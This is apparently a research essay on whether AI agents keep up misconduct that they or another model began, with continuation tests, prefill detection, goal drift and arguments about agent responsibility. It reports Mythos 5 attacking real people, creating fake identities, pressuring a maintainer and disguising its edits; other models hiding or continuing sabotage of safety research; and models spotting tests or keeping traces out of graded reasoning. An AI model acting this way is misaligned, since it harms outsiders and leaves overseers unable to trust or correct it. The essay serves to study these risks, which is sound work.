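Three turns are a tiny part of such a long run, so distance alone probably did not weaken the message's effect. The message's position may matter because the model has to respond directly to a message that comes last, but no longer has to after one further turn. That first turn accounts for 35 of the 50 percentage points by which the stopping rate fell.

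The turns after the message apparently came from the original run, which did not contain the message. The edited record therefore makes it look as if Mythos 5 received a clear order and ignored it up to three times. A text predictor that infers a writer's character from the text would expect this writer to ignore the order again. On this reading, the model's own text still drives the misconduct, but by serving as evidence that the writer is disobedient.

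A researcher could separate these explanations by placing three turns of permitted work after the message instead. If Mythos 5 then stopped about 90% of the time, its out-of-scope activity would be the cause. If it stopped only 40% of the time, any intervening text would have the same effect.

A related test used the research model, whose target had shut down partway through its task. Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if a fault made it impossible. When the team restarted the model at the moment it discovered the shutdown, it quit within four turns every time. When the team restarted it later, while it was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in only 40% of runs. By then it had done more work to find the target, but it had also reached the internet, which gave it more places to look.

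Momentum affects how long misconduct is likely to last. If the research model had an independent 5.5% chance of backing off in each set of ten actions, the probability of it still attacking after 500 actions would be $0.945^{50}$, or about 6%. But if continuing the attack makes further attacks more likely, the model could keep attacking indefinitely. Anthropic is unsure which is closer to the truth.

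### Other models on the same records

Anthropic also gave the three incident records to other Claude models as if those models had written them. Each run began just before the original model took a harmful step, and the new model took a single turn. The table shows how often a model did not go ahead with the harmful step.

| Record | The model that wrote it | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
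| Mythos 5's | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| The research model's | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7's | 17% | 48% | 82% |

Of the nine models in the test, Mythos 5 was the least likely to stop on its own record. The other two models that wrote records also had the lowest stopping rate on their own, or tied for the lowest. One would expect this if a model's own text influences it more than text from elsewhere, as Macar and colleagues found with blackmail.

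But the way Anthropic chose the records could produce the same result. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only four incidents of this severity. It then picked the points where the original model had gone ahead, and a model that went ahead once at a given point is likely to do so again.

Another set of replays favors this second explanation. Anthropic restarted the models from the point where the research model had backed off from a company it recognized as real. The research model backed off again in 5.5% of replays, more often than any other model except Mythos 5.1, which did so in about 14%. Mythos 5 backed off in under 1%, and the other six never did. If a model's own text always pulled it further into an attack, the research model should have been among the least likely to back off here too.

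Anthropic warns that these replays don't reliably show what the newer models would do, because the newer models were continuing another model's actions, and for only one turn. The rates also depend on what counts as going ahead. Mythos 5 went ahead in about 77% of these replays from action 67, but acted outside the practice network in about 45% of runs in the experiment with altered evidence.

Still, in the replays, Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always stopped at the point where Mythos 5 usually went ahead, so the record did not determine the outcome. This suggests that the models differ in disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way that comes from a model's trained weights.

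### A training choice Anthropic regrets

Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it found a training decision that probably made the bias worse. It had trained two versions of the model. It trained one on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded it only for accepting failure and not trying to get around the obstacle. It did not train the other on such tasks, and also penalized it for asking unnecessary questions.

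Weak evidence suggested that the impossible tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released it as Mythos 5 and now calls removing the tasks a mistake.

A later experiment supports this view. Anthropic took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it on a wider range of alignment tasks than Mythos 5 had received. It then scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), using the same simulated scenarios for every version. The midway copy averaged about 5.2 before the added training and about 2.8 after it, while Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1. The differences therefore came from training, not the scenarios.

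Mythos 5 had also used the simulation excuse during training. In about 0.025% of training episodes, it justified reckless or dishonest acts by writing that a website or application was simulated. It was right, because Anthropic had built mock websites for these tasks. Anthropic suspects that training in simulations may have made its models more likely to assume they are in one when unsure. The share of such episodes fell during Mythos 5's training, so rewards do not seem to have strengthened the habit.

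### Attacking a software maintainer

On July 28, 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the institute's test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes their review of 122 runs by seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs among Mythos 5's 43.

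In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. A faulty prompt also made some runs appear impossible to complete within the rules. But agents also attacked outsiders in some runs where they had the information they needed, so the faulty prompt does not fully explain the attacks.

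One agent left public messages that explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. An agent's text can therefore influence other runs through the internet, even though the runs share no context.

### Sixteen corrections

Mythos 5's context was too small for its whole task, so it worked partly from a summary produced by compaction. This summary presented guesses as facts. It called the people Mythos 5 was targeting "personas" and described the maintainer as an AI agent. The evidence that the maintainer was an AI was a project file containing instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, which many human programmers use.

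Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI replaced the misleading words with neutral ones before all their experiments. This gave every test a fair starting point, but they therefore did not measure how much the original wording had contributed.

They then made up to 16 further corrections to the summary. Some added, for example, that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the model was on the live internet, and that an attack would affect real people. Others removed details that Mythos 5 had cited as signs of a simulation. The team resumed the task 25 times for each even number of corrections from 0 to 16, with a limit of 50 turns. Another model simulated the results of Mythos 5's commands, so nothing reached the real internet. Separately, the team asked Mythos 5 whether continuing would harm a real person and fall outside the exercise.

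After about four corrections, Mythos 5 wrote more than half the time that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued in all 25 runs with all 16 corrections. A run counted as continuing if the model carried out, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer.

Finally, the team added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which also instructed the model to undo what it had already done to the maintainers. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The instruction worked in the other 22, which shows that the contents of the summary affected the model's behavior. However, one of the 16 corrections had already stated that the maintainers were not authorized targets, and it had never prevented an attack.

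These results point to a disposition in Mythos 5. Replacing the false statements about the maintainer with true ones did not make the attack less frequent, as it should have if those statements had caused it. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, never attacked when given the same summaries, so the text cannot be the whole explanation for Mythos 5's behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favored models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, but they don't know enough about Anthropic's training to test this.

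### The plan that stayed in the summary

The corrections changed the facts in the summary but left much of Mythos 5's earlier work in place. The summary still listed a working fake account, malicious files the model had prepared, and a message it had already posted to trick the maintainer.

Most importantly, it still contained a ranked list of next steps. The first was to watch for a response to the message, and the second was to submit malicious code if none came. The last was to attack permitted parts of the network if this approach stalled. One correction added a note that the malicious code would not help reach the flag, but left the step in the list.

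Mythos 5 resumed work with both a warning that its plan would hurt real people and the plan itself, ready to carry out. The experiment does not rule out that the plan kept the attack going. A stricter test would keep all 16 corrections but delete the list of steps, the prepared files and the record of the posted message. If Mythos 5 still attacked, that would be much stronger evidence of a disposition to attack. If it stopped, its own plan would explain much of the behavior, even though Opus 5.5 disregarded that plan.

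### More certain as the attack went on

In the runs with all 16 corrections, Järviniemi and colleagues also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. The longer it had been attacking, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help with its task. The number of invalid arguments in its answers rose as well.

New evidence does not seem to explain this. The team had Opus 5 read only the commands and their results, without Mythos 5's reasoning. In 18 of the 25 runs, it judged the results to be evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise. It found no evidence either way in six runs and evidence for a link in one. Mythos 5 rarely wrote that the command results might be simulated, so a poor imitation of the internet is unlikely to explain it either.

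This is the best evidence from the AISI experiments that the model's own activity changed its assessment, because its disposition was constant within a run but its answers became more biased as it wrote and acted more. However, the trend is in what Mythos 5 said. It had been attacking from the start of these runs, so its growing certainty cannot explain why it began attacking.

Every invalid argument the team found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In some of them, Mythos 5 mistook its own actions for evidence. It pointed out that the project matched the theme of the exercise, although it had found the project by searching for that theme. In a few answers, it cited its own posted message and its plan to submit code, reasoning that the whole attack assumed an automated agent at the other end. This is close to the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described.

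### Newer models

Two sets of simulated exercises tested what models do when they have not already begun an attack. Anthropic ran each model 150 times while another model adjusted the scenario to try to provoke misconduct. Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 scenarios, each opening with a constructed summary of failed attempts at the exercise.

| Model | Committed a severely harmful act (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (Järviniemi and colleagues) |
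|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 0% |

Mythos 5 had the highest rate in both sets, which supports the view that it was unusually disposed to attack. Newer Claude models had much lower rates, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked more often than the two earlier OpenAI models.

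Some of these rates may be misleading. Newer Claude models may have behaved well in the AISI scenarios because they recognized the test. They were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its command results were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network. In Anthropic's exercises, every model that committed a severely harmful act had described at least part of the situation as fake, which was true in this case.

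A low rate can also reflect a lack of opportunity. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, they most often cited a practical obstacle in their reasoning. Opus 4.8 also ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs. Models other than these three mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

Several models behaved much worse when they took over Mythos 5's attack on the maintainer. GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never tried to deliver malicious code in the 100 scenarios. But when given the edited summary from the AISI incident, both models and Opus 5 frequently continued the attack, including in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The comparison is rough because preparing an attack counted as continuing it, while the table counts only attempts to deliver malicious code. Still, it suggests that an inherited plan can lead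 a model to continue an attack it would rarely start.

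## Tests that start a model midway through a misdeed

A continuation test starts a model partway through a trajectory in which misconduct has already begun and measures whether the model continues the misconduct. Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 attacks worked this way, but they depended on a few real incidents. Researchers can also have another model write the misconduct, which lets them test a model in many situations it has never reached by itself. The tested model then continues a history it did not write, so the results predict its ordinary behavior only if it treats another model's text much as it treats its own.

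### Sabotage that another model began

In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026), Kirk, Souly and colleagues tested four Claude models as research agents inside a fictional AI company. AI companies increasingly use models for their own safety research, and a model that quietly spoiled an experiment could make later models less safe. The 297 test scenarios differ in the research's purpose, its method, and whether it threatens the tested model's continued operation.

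In one test, the model received a complete task and had opportunities to sabotage it. The continuation test had four steps:

1. A separate model generated a realistic trajectory in which an agent's reasoning and actions showed that it meant to sabotage the research.
2. The team cut the trajectory at various points.
3. The tested model received everything before the cut as its own task history and carried on from there.
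4. Grading models, with human reviewers, judged whether it exposed and corrected the sabotage or actively continued it.

No model sabotaged research unprompted. When sabotage was already under way, most models continued it in a small share of cases, according to UK AISI's blog post of the same title. The last column covers only cases in which the history contained reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage.

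| Model | Actively continued the sabotage | Reasoned about sabotage but presented the work as benign |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 5–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | – |

If the 65% held for all of its continuations, Mythos Preview would have hidden ongoing sabotage in four or five of every 100 cases, compared with fewer than one in 100 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. UK AISI does not know what causes the difference. Mythos Preview may have been imitating an agent that was already being secretive, but the history alone does not explain the secrecy, because the two older models also continued some histories of this kind and rarely hid what they were doing.

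Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes it as the company's best-aligned model so far "by essentially all available measures". Its continuation rate, the highest of the four models, doesn't contradict this, because a model that is unlikely to start misconduct can still be more likely than others to continue it once it is under way.

### From continuation rates to real risk

UK AISI considers the continuation test less direct evidence than the unprompted one, because models may never encounter such histories in real use. It runs the test anyway because, when several models share a research project, one may take over a task that another has started to sabotage, and it should notice and repair the damage. It also says that models that continue sabotage might be more likely to start it in situations the scenarios don't cover, although the relationship is unclear.

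For a model working alone, the chance that it sabotages a task and keeps going is

$$P(\text{sustained sabotage}) = P(\text{start}) \times P(\text{continue} \mid \text{start})$$

The unprompted test estimates the first factor. It found no sabotage in 297 scenarios, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1% if each scenario counts as one independent trial. Multiplying that 1% by Mythos Preview's 7% gives at most about seven cases in 10,000 tasks.

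But 7% is probably too low for the second factor. When a model starts sabotage itself, the situation already inclined it to do so, and its own written reasoning supported the choice. The same model placed in the middle of another agent's plan may have no such inclination. A low continuation rate on another agent's history is therefore weak evidence that a model would stop misbehavior it had started itself.

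The results also depend on whether the models recognized the test. When asked, all four could reliably tell the scenarios from records of real use. Kirk and colleagues report that the pre-release version of Opus 4.7 was notably more likely than the others to suspect a test without being asked. Its perfect score could therefore reflect better conduct, better recognition of the test, or both.

Models' awareness of being tested is a growing problem. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects figures from Anthropic's general behavioral audit, in which investigators use tools that read a model's internal states. Awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 32% of transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, which was released in November 2026. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about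 whether this awareness made the models behave better or worse, or by how much.

Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 in most alignment measures but became slightly more susceptible to prefills, according to Anthropic's June 2026 system card. General progress on alignment therefore does not guarantee progress on this weakness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, ranks that model among the best the company has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Graders of continuation tests who look for mismatches between reasoning and output could miss sabotage by a model that kept signs of it out of its reasoning.

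### Recognizing inserted text

Prefill awareness is a model's ability to distinguish its own earlier text from text that someone else inserted into its turns. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) measured it mainly with harmless preferences. If a model rejects a prefilled plan to take over the world, it may have detected the insertion, or it may have been trained to reject such plans. Developers don't train chatbots to prefer small independent video games to blockbusters, so rejecting a prefilled preference of this kind is better evidence that the model detected the insertion.

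The team asked each model to choose between two options in seven different wordings and kept only the questions on which its choice never changed. It then inserted text arguing for the other option, as the model's reasoning, as the first 25 or so words of its reply, or as an earlier answer. Wang and colleagues recorded two outcomes:

- Detection: when asked afterward, the model said that somebody else had inserted the text.
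- Resistance: the model moved away from the inserted position, whether or not it recognized the text as foreign.

Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the opposing insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged text it had written itself. It resisted 48.6% of the inserted reasoning. With inserted reasoning, it resisted without detecting the insertion in 25% of trials and complied despite detecting it in 11%. When the insertion opened a reply, those figures were 12% and 28%.

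Anthropic's models were much better at detecting inserted reasoning when another model had rephrased it, but rephrasing had little consistent effect on whether they resisted it. Resistance depended mainly on whether the insertion opposed the model's usual choice. So a model can return to its normal behavior without detecting that someone has edited its context.

In continuation tests, most of what looks like a model's suspicion that it didn't take the earlier steps may be ordinary good behavior. If a model abandons sabotage because it objects to sabotage, the test has worked as intended. The result is misleading only if the model stops because it recognizes the earlier steps as someone else's and would have continued its own.

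Wang and colleagues also ran an early version of a continuation test with badly misaligned histories. When asked afterward who had written the earlier turns, Opus 4.5 answered "not me" in 88% of cases. The team had no control for this figure because they could not easily get the model to produce comparable misconduct on its own. Opus 4.5 might therefore disown any misconduct, including its own.

Other results make that possibility more plausible. When shown records of agents fixing software, Claude Opus 4.6 said almost none were its own, and rejected even most of its own successful work. Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a record as theirs if the fix had succeeded. In another case, the testing software had added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that it hadn't written the messages. Removing the tags changed the results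 substantially. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often rely on such superficial cues rather than a deeper sense of authorship.

In a further test, the team replaced one assistant turn in ordinary recorded conversations with text from another source. When asked, several of the 14 models could tell replaced turns from original ones better than chance. When told only to continue, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. In one case, the inserted turn contained a boast about committing fraud, and Opus 4.5 wrote that these were "not things I would actually say". The original turns came from public chat collections, so this test measures whether a model notices a mismatch, which is easier to study than whether it recognizes its own writing.

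Kirk and colleagues found low prefill awareness in all four of their models, which seems to conflict with the 88%. But they tested different models, and they refined their sabotage trajectories over several rounds to make them realistic, so the trajectories may have contained fewer giveaways. Models also detect prefills far more often when asked directly than during normal work. With Wang and colleagues' strongest prompting, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of inserted reasoning, though warning models about insertions in advance also led them to flag more untouched text.

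### Continuing an example or consulting a document

A harmful history can also affect answers on unrelated subjects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment, in which models trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Afonin and colleagues then found in-context emergent misalignment, in which a few bad examples in the prompt have a similar effect without any change to the weights. They explained it as a conflict between staying safe and following the context, and found that telling models to prioritize the context made the misalignment worse.

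Their prompts presented harmful answers as a series of questions and responses, ending with an empty space for the model's next response. This format exposes the model to harmful text and prompts it to write more. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, separated these two effects. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, worded identically whether presented as an assistant's example answers or as documents to consult. The model then answered 64 questions, mostly on other subjects.

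Gemini gave misaligned responses less than 1% of the time with the documents and about 30 percentage points more often with the example answers. The gap appeared with all ten sets of advice and remained when the team left out every question related to money, physical risk, medicine, crime or vulnerable people. For example, when a user described feeling isolated after moving abroad, Gemini with the example answers suggested cutting off existing social support to force an adjustment. After reading the same advice as documents, it suggested learning the language gradually and building a community.

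The question-and-answer layout was not responsible, since it had no effect when the prompt labeled the pairs as bad examples. What mattered was whether the prompt invited the model to continue the behavior. With the financial advice, Gemini gave these rates of misaligned answers:

| Form of the harmful advice | No request to continue it | Request to continue its style |
|---|---|---|
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% | 52.3% |
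| Documents | 0% | 68.0% |

A request to continue safe advice of the same length produced no misaligned answers, so the request was harmful only when combined with harmful content. Simple obedience would produce the same result, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that follows instructions will write bad advice when told to imitate it.

The most relevant comparison for self-generated context used real conversation histories, with harmful answers placed either in the model's own earlier turns or in the results of a software tool. Without a request to continue, misaligned answers stayed below 5% in every case, so harmful text in a model's own turns had little broad effect by itself. With the request, Gemini followed both kinds of history. Apparent authorship made a large difference for Grok 4.1, which gave misaligned answers 35% of the time after financial advice presented as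 its own and 19% after sports advice presented as its own, but less than 2% of the time when the same words came from a tool.

An agent's situation may be closer to the version with the request, because an agent halfway through a task has standing instructions to finish it, while a chatbot that has given bad financial advice can answer a question about loneliness without referring to that advice. None of these experiments tested agents, however, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap between examples and documents. In Gemini, the gap was largest with two to eight financial examples and shrank in longer contexts as refusals became more common, whereas a steadily growing influence from past text would have widened it.

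When Liu and colleagues added a system message marking the harmful material as untrusted evidence, the rate of misaligned answers from susceptible models fell from 40–56% to zero, even though the user's message still asked the model to continue the pattern. The team did not test attacks designed to defeat the system message. Developers who merge tool results, stored examples and a model's own turns into one block of text remove labels that some models use.

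### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

An agent can also inherit a departure from its instructions that is not obviously wrong. Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied it by having a model manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt sets a goal, such as maximizing profit, while emails and news reports push the model toward a competing one, such as cutting emissions.

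They investigated why agents that had pursued one goal for a while failed to switch to another. When they replaced the first phase with a long message repeating a single token, the agents drifted little, so distance from the instructions was not enough to cause drift. Drift was higher when they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with repeated random sentences. They attributed drift mainly to models continuing a pattern. However, replacing the replies also removed the agent's own trades, so the agent could not have been copying them in that condition. It may instead have continued a pattern of not trading, or responded to the user's messages.

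Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same simulation to test newer models. Under pressure from emails and news, only the older GPT-4o-mini abandoned the profit goal over 30 steps. The team then gave each newer model a record in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, and let it manage the fund for ten more steps. They scored drift as

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

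where the $B$ terms are the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, the money in stocks that serve the competing goal, and the whole budget. If the fund is fully invested, the score is simply the share of money in the wrong stocks.

Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted on their own, now moved further from the profit goal. Reasoning models resisted better, but the thinking versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often identified the right goal and still failed to pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. Models that in a separate test followed the system prompt over a conflicting user message were not reliably better at resisting drift. Qwen3-235B, for example, did fairly well on that test but still inherited the drift.

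In a related test, GPT-4o-mini was supposed to cut emissions for a time and then return to seeking profit. Newer models took over, inheriting its stock portfolio, after the deadline for switching. They put new money into profitable stocks but kept the environmental ones they had inherited. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model inherits $10 million with $8 million in the wrong stocks, then invests another $10 million correctly and sells nothing. Its drift score is 0.4, even though every purchase it made served the goal. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt explicitly told the model to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. But a model could fail to sell the inherited stocks without adopting the earlier agent's goal.

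The simulation also sends messages of praise when an agent drifts, so a model taking over from GPT-4o-mini read both the earlier trades and the praise for them in the record. The experiment does not show which had more influence.

The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the team told models to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. When models continued from a record of drift under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably. The others may have recovered because the task is simpler. A drift score measures obedience, so an agent that treated the sickest patients first counted as drifting here.

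### Borrowed and self-written histories compared

Menon and colleagues expected models to drift more when they had produced the history themselves, and tested this case. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps. The team then rewrote the original system prompt to call for lower emissions, without telling the model, and let the same model continue for ten more steps.

| Model | After GPT-4o-mini's drift | After its own work toward the old goal |
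|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Returned to the assigned goal | Switched to the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | Adopted the drift | Switched to the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Identified the goal but pursued it poorly | Usually switched |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopted the drift | Kept to the old goal |

The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept to the old goal after its own work. Gemini's results go against the expectation, since it followed another model's history but not its own. But the two tests differ in more than who produced the history. In the second, the model had done exactly what its instructions said at the time, so its history contained no drift. The table therefore doesn't show whether the same misstep influences the model that made it more than it influences another model.

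A history that the model did not write is suitable for testing what happens when one agent takes over from another, because a real successor would also receive text it did not write. Menon and colleagues' result therefore means that a company that hands a task from a cheap model to a better one cannot assume the better model will correct the cheap one's misbehavior.

Histories that the tested model didn't write are a poorer substitute for studying how it continues its own misconduct, and most of the evidence suggests that they understate the risk. In the Gemma and blackmail experiments, a model's own text influenced it more than text that came, or seemed to come, from elsewhere. Wang and colleagues also cite a finding by Khullar and colleagues that models judge actions more favorably when the models themselves appear to have taken them. A convincing prefill could reproduce an effect of apparent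 authorship, but not reasoning that fits the tested model's own inclinations.

Testing a model on a history it didn't write can also overstate the risk, because the history may contain acts that a careful model would almost never have committed. The test then measures how the model continues another character's behavior. The 0% for Opus 4.7 and the 7% for Mythos Preview are therefore more useful for comparing how the models react to the same kind of material than for estimating how often either would persist in sabotage it had started itself.

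A crossed experiment could measure the effect of authorship directly. Researchers would collect records of runs in which two models, A and B, each began some misconduct unprompted, then restart both models from both sets of records. In an invented example, A continues the misconduct in 60% of restarts from its own records and 40% from B's, while B continues in 30% from its own and 10% from A's. Each model continues 20 percentage points more often from its own records. That pattern could not appear in both models just because A is more prone to misconduct or because one set of records leads to more of it. To avoid the selection problem in Anthropic's replays, the researchers would have to choose the restart points by a fixed rule, such as five actions after the first harmful step.

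## Does self-generated context belong to the agent or its environment?

Researchers who edit a model's transcript and restart the model from it treat the model's earlier text as an input, much like a user's message. In ordinary use, though, the model's own weights made that text likely. One can therefore count self-generated context as part of the environment or as part of the agent. The answer could also depend on whether the model wrote the text, or on whether one is judging the weights or the whole trajectory. The choice matters because the same model can look safe on one view and dangerous on another.

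### Text the model can no longer change

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, treats anything an agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. The boundary is the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge or its body, so a robot's motors and a person's muscles usually count as part of the environment.

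By this rule, a model's past tokens are environment too, because the model can add to them but can't change them. Write $s_t$ for the context at step $t$, $a_t$ for the token the model adds and $o_t$ for any text that a user or tool adds after it. The next context is the three joined end to end:

$$s_{t+1} = s_t \, a_t \, o_t$$

The turn labels are the only part of $s_t$ that records who wrote it. If a stranger had typed the same tokens under the same labels, the model would assign the same probabilities to the next token.

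A model that receives its own text as a prefill ends up in nearly the same internal state as if it had just written it. For every token it processes, a model computes and stores lists of numbers that later steps use. When a conversation moves to another server, the company usually doesn't send these numbers along. The new server runs the same model over the transcript and computes them again. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), the result is essentially the same, with only tiny rounding differences.

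Macar and colleagues found that a model's own sentences changed its decisions more than sentences from elsewhere. Differences between the sentences themselves help explain this result, because an exact copy of the model's own sentence, typed by hand in the same place, would have had the same effect.

The main objection to counting a model's own outputs as part of its environment is that this environment does almost nothing. In Sutton and Barto's framework, an environment responds to actions in its own way, as a road does to a car. But when a model writes a long chain of reasoning, the observation $o_t$ is empty, and the environment only stores the text. Everything after the prompt comes from the weights and the random draws. If the model writes an excuse and then acts on it, attributing the action to the environment explains very little.

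The rule is also meant for setting up learning problems, not for assigning responsibility. A person is responsible for throwing a punch even if the rule counts their arm as part of the environment. Sutton and Barto say the state an agent responds to can be "entirely mental", such as being unsure where an object is, so calling the context a state doesn't make it external in the everyday sense.

### Context as memory

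The best case for counting the context as part of the agent is that it works as the model's memory. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. He wants to visit a museum, so he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. They argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. If he had written 51st Street by mistake, he would have walked there instead, even though nothing inside his head would have been different.

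They list four features that make the notebook count. A model's own text has most of them:

| Feature | Otto's notebook | The model's own earlier text | Text inserted into the model's turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in use | He rarely acts without it | In the context at every step until someone removes it | The same |
| Easy to consult | He carries it everywhere | Yes, though less reliably in a long context | The same |
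| Accepted automatically | Yes | Often | Often |
| Accepted when first recorded | Yes | The model produced it | No |

Reinforcement learning researchers have built agents that include their own memory. *Learning Policies with External Memory* describes an agent made of a set of memory bits and a learner that reads the bits and can change them. The bits are input to the learner but part of the whole agent. *The act of remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar agent that chooses two actions at each step, one that changes the environment and one that changes its memory. With a good enough memory, a learner that responds only to its latest input can behave optimally. A language model resembles this learner because its weights stay fixed and its context keeps a record of the past.

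Excluding memory from the agent also leaves very little of the agent. Clark and Chalmers mention Herbert Simon's suggestion that even a person's own memory is an external resource that thought processes search. They suspect most people would find that this makes the mind "shrink too small". Without its context, a language model could write one token and then have no record of what it was doing.

### What holds a conversation together

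In 2025 Chalmers applied a related idea to chatbots in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He argues that people talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation, which he calls a thread, and not to a model or a piece of hardware. He defines a thread, in a passage quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), as a series of running copies of a model, each of which receives the previous one's conversational history as its context. On this view, the text makes the agent at the end of a conversation the same one as at the start.

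The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks a transcript is not enough to make the replies in a conversation the work of a single interlocutor. In a passage quoted in *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, he imagines a clinic where patients see a different doctor at every visit. Even very detailed notes don't make the next doctor the same person as the last. The post replies that a doctor brings much more to an appointment than the notes, while the text is everything a model receives. A fair comparison would give each new doctor an identical brain and an identical history of experiences, and it would then be less obvious that the patient was seeing a different doctor.

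Beckmann and Butlin add that internal links, as well as the transcript, connect one step to the next. When Llama 3 70B predicts the token after its 101st, it can draw on 64,000 links to earlier positions. Some such links carry something like a plan. When Claude was asked to rhyme with "grab it", an internal feature for "rabbit" was active before Claude began the second line, and it steered the line toward that word.

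Beckmann and Butlin disagree with Chalmers about what happens when a different model takes over a conversation. The new model computes its own internal states from the transcript, so if it took over in the middle of Claude's line, it might aim for "habit" instead. Chalmers would count the conversation as one continuing thread, while Beckmann and Butlin count two minds, one after the other. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5's record to Claude Opus 5, the new model stopped where the old one had usually gone ahead. Treating the two as one agent that changed its mind would hide the experiment's most useful result, that the models differ.

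### Tracing harm to an earlier choice

Responsibility for a harmful act can also depend on earlier choices. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, describe Dan, who gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian. By then his reflexes are too poor for him to avoid the accident. Most people still hold him responsible, because he could have chosen not to get drunk and should have known where it might lead. Basing responsibility on an earlier choice in this way is called tracing, and it requires both control over that choice and some ability to foresee the result.

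Vargas argues in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) that the second requirement often fails. His example is Jeff, who makes himself rude at 15 to attract girls and, as a middle-aged manager, fires people cruelly. No 15-year-old could have foreseen those dismissals. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that Jeff only had to foresee that a rude person would treat some people badly.

To apply tracing to a model, we look for the early text that made later harm likely. More than 1,300 actions before it published its malicious package, Mythos 5 wrote that a real upload would be an attack on outsiders. On Fischer and Tognazzini's account, it wouldn't need to have foreseen which machines would install the package to be responsible, only that publishing might hurt somebody. Tracing may not be necessary here, because Mythos 5 had not lost the ability to stop. It usually did stop when a reminder of the task's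 limits came last in its context.

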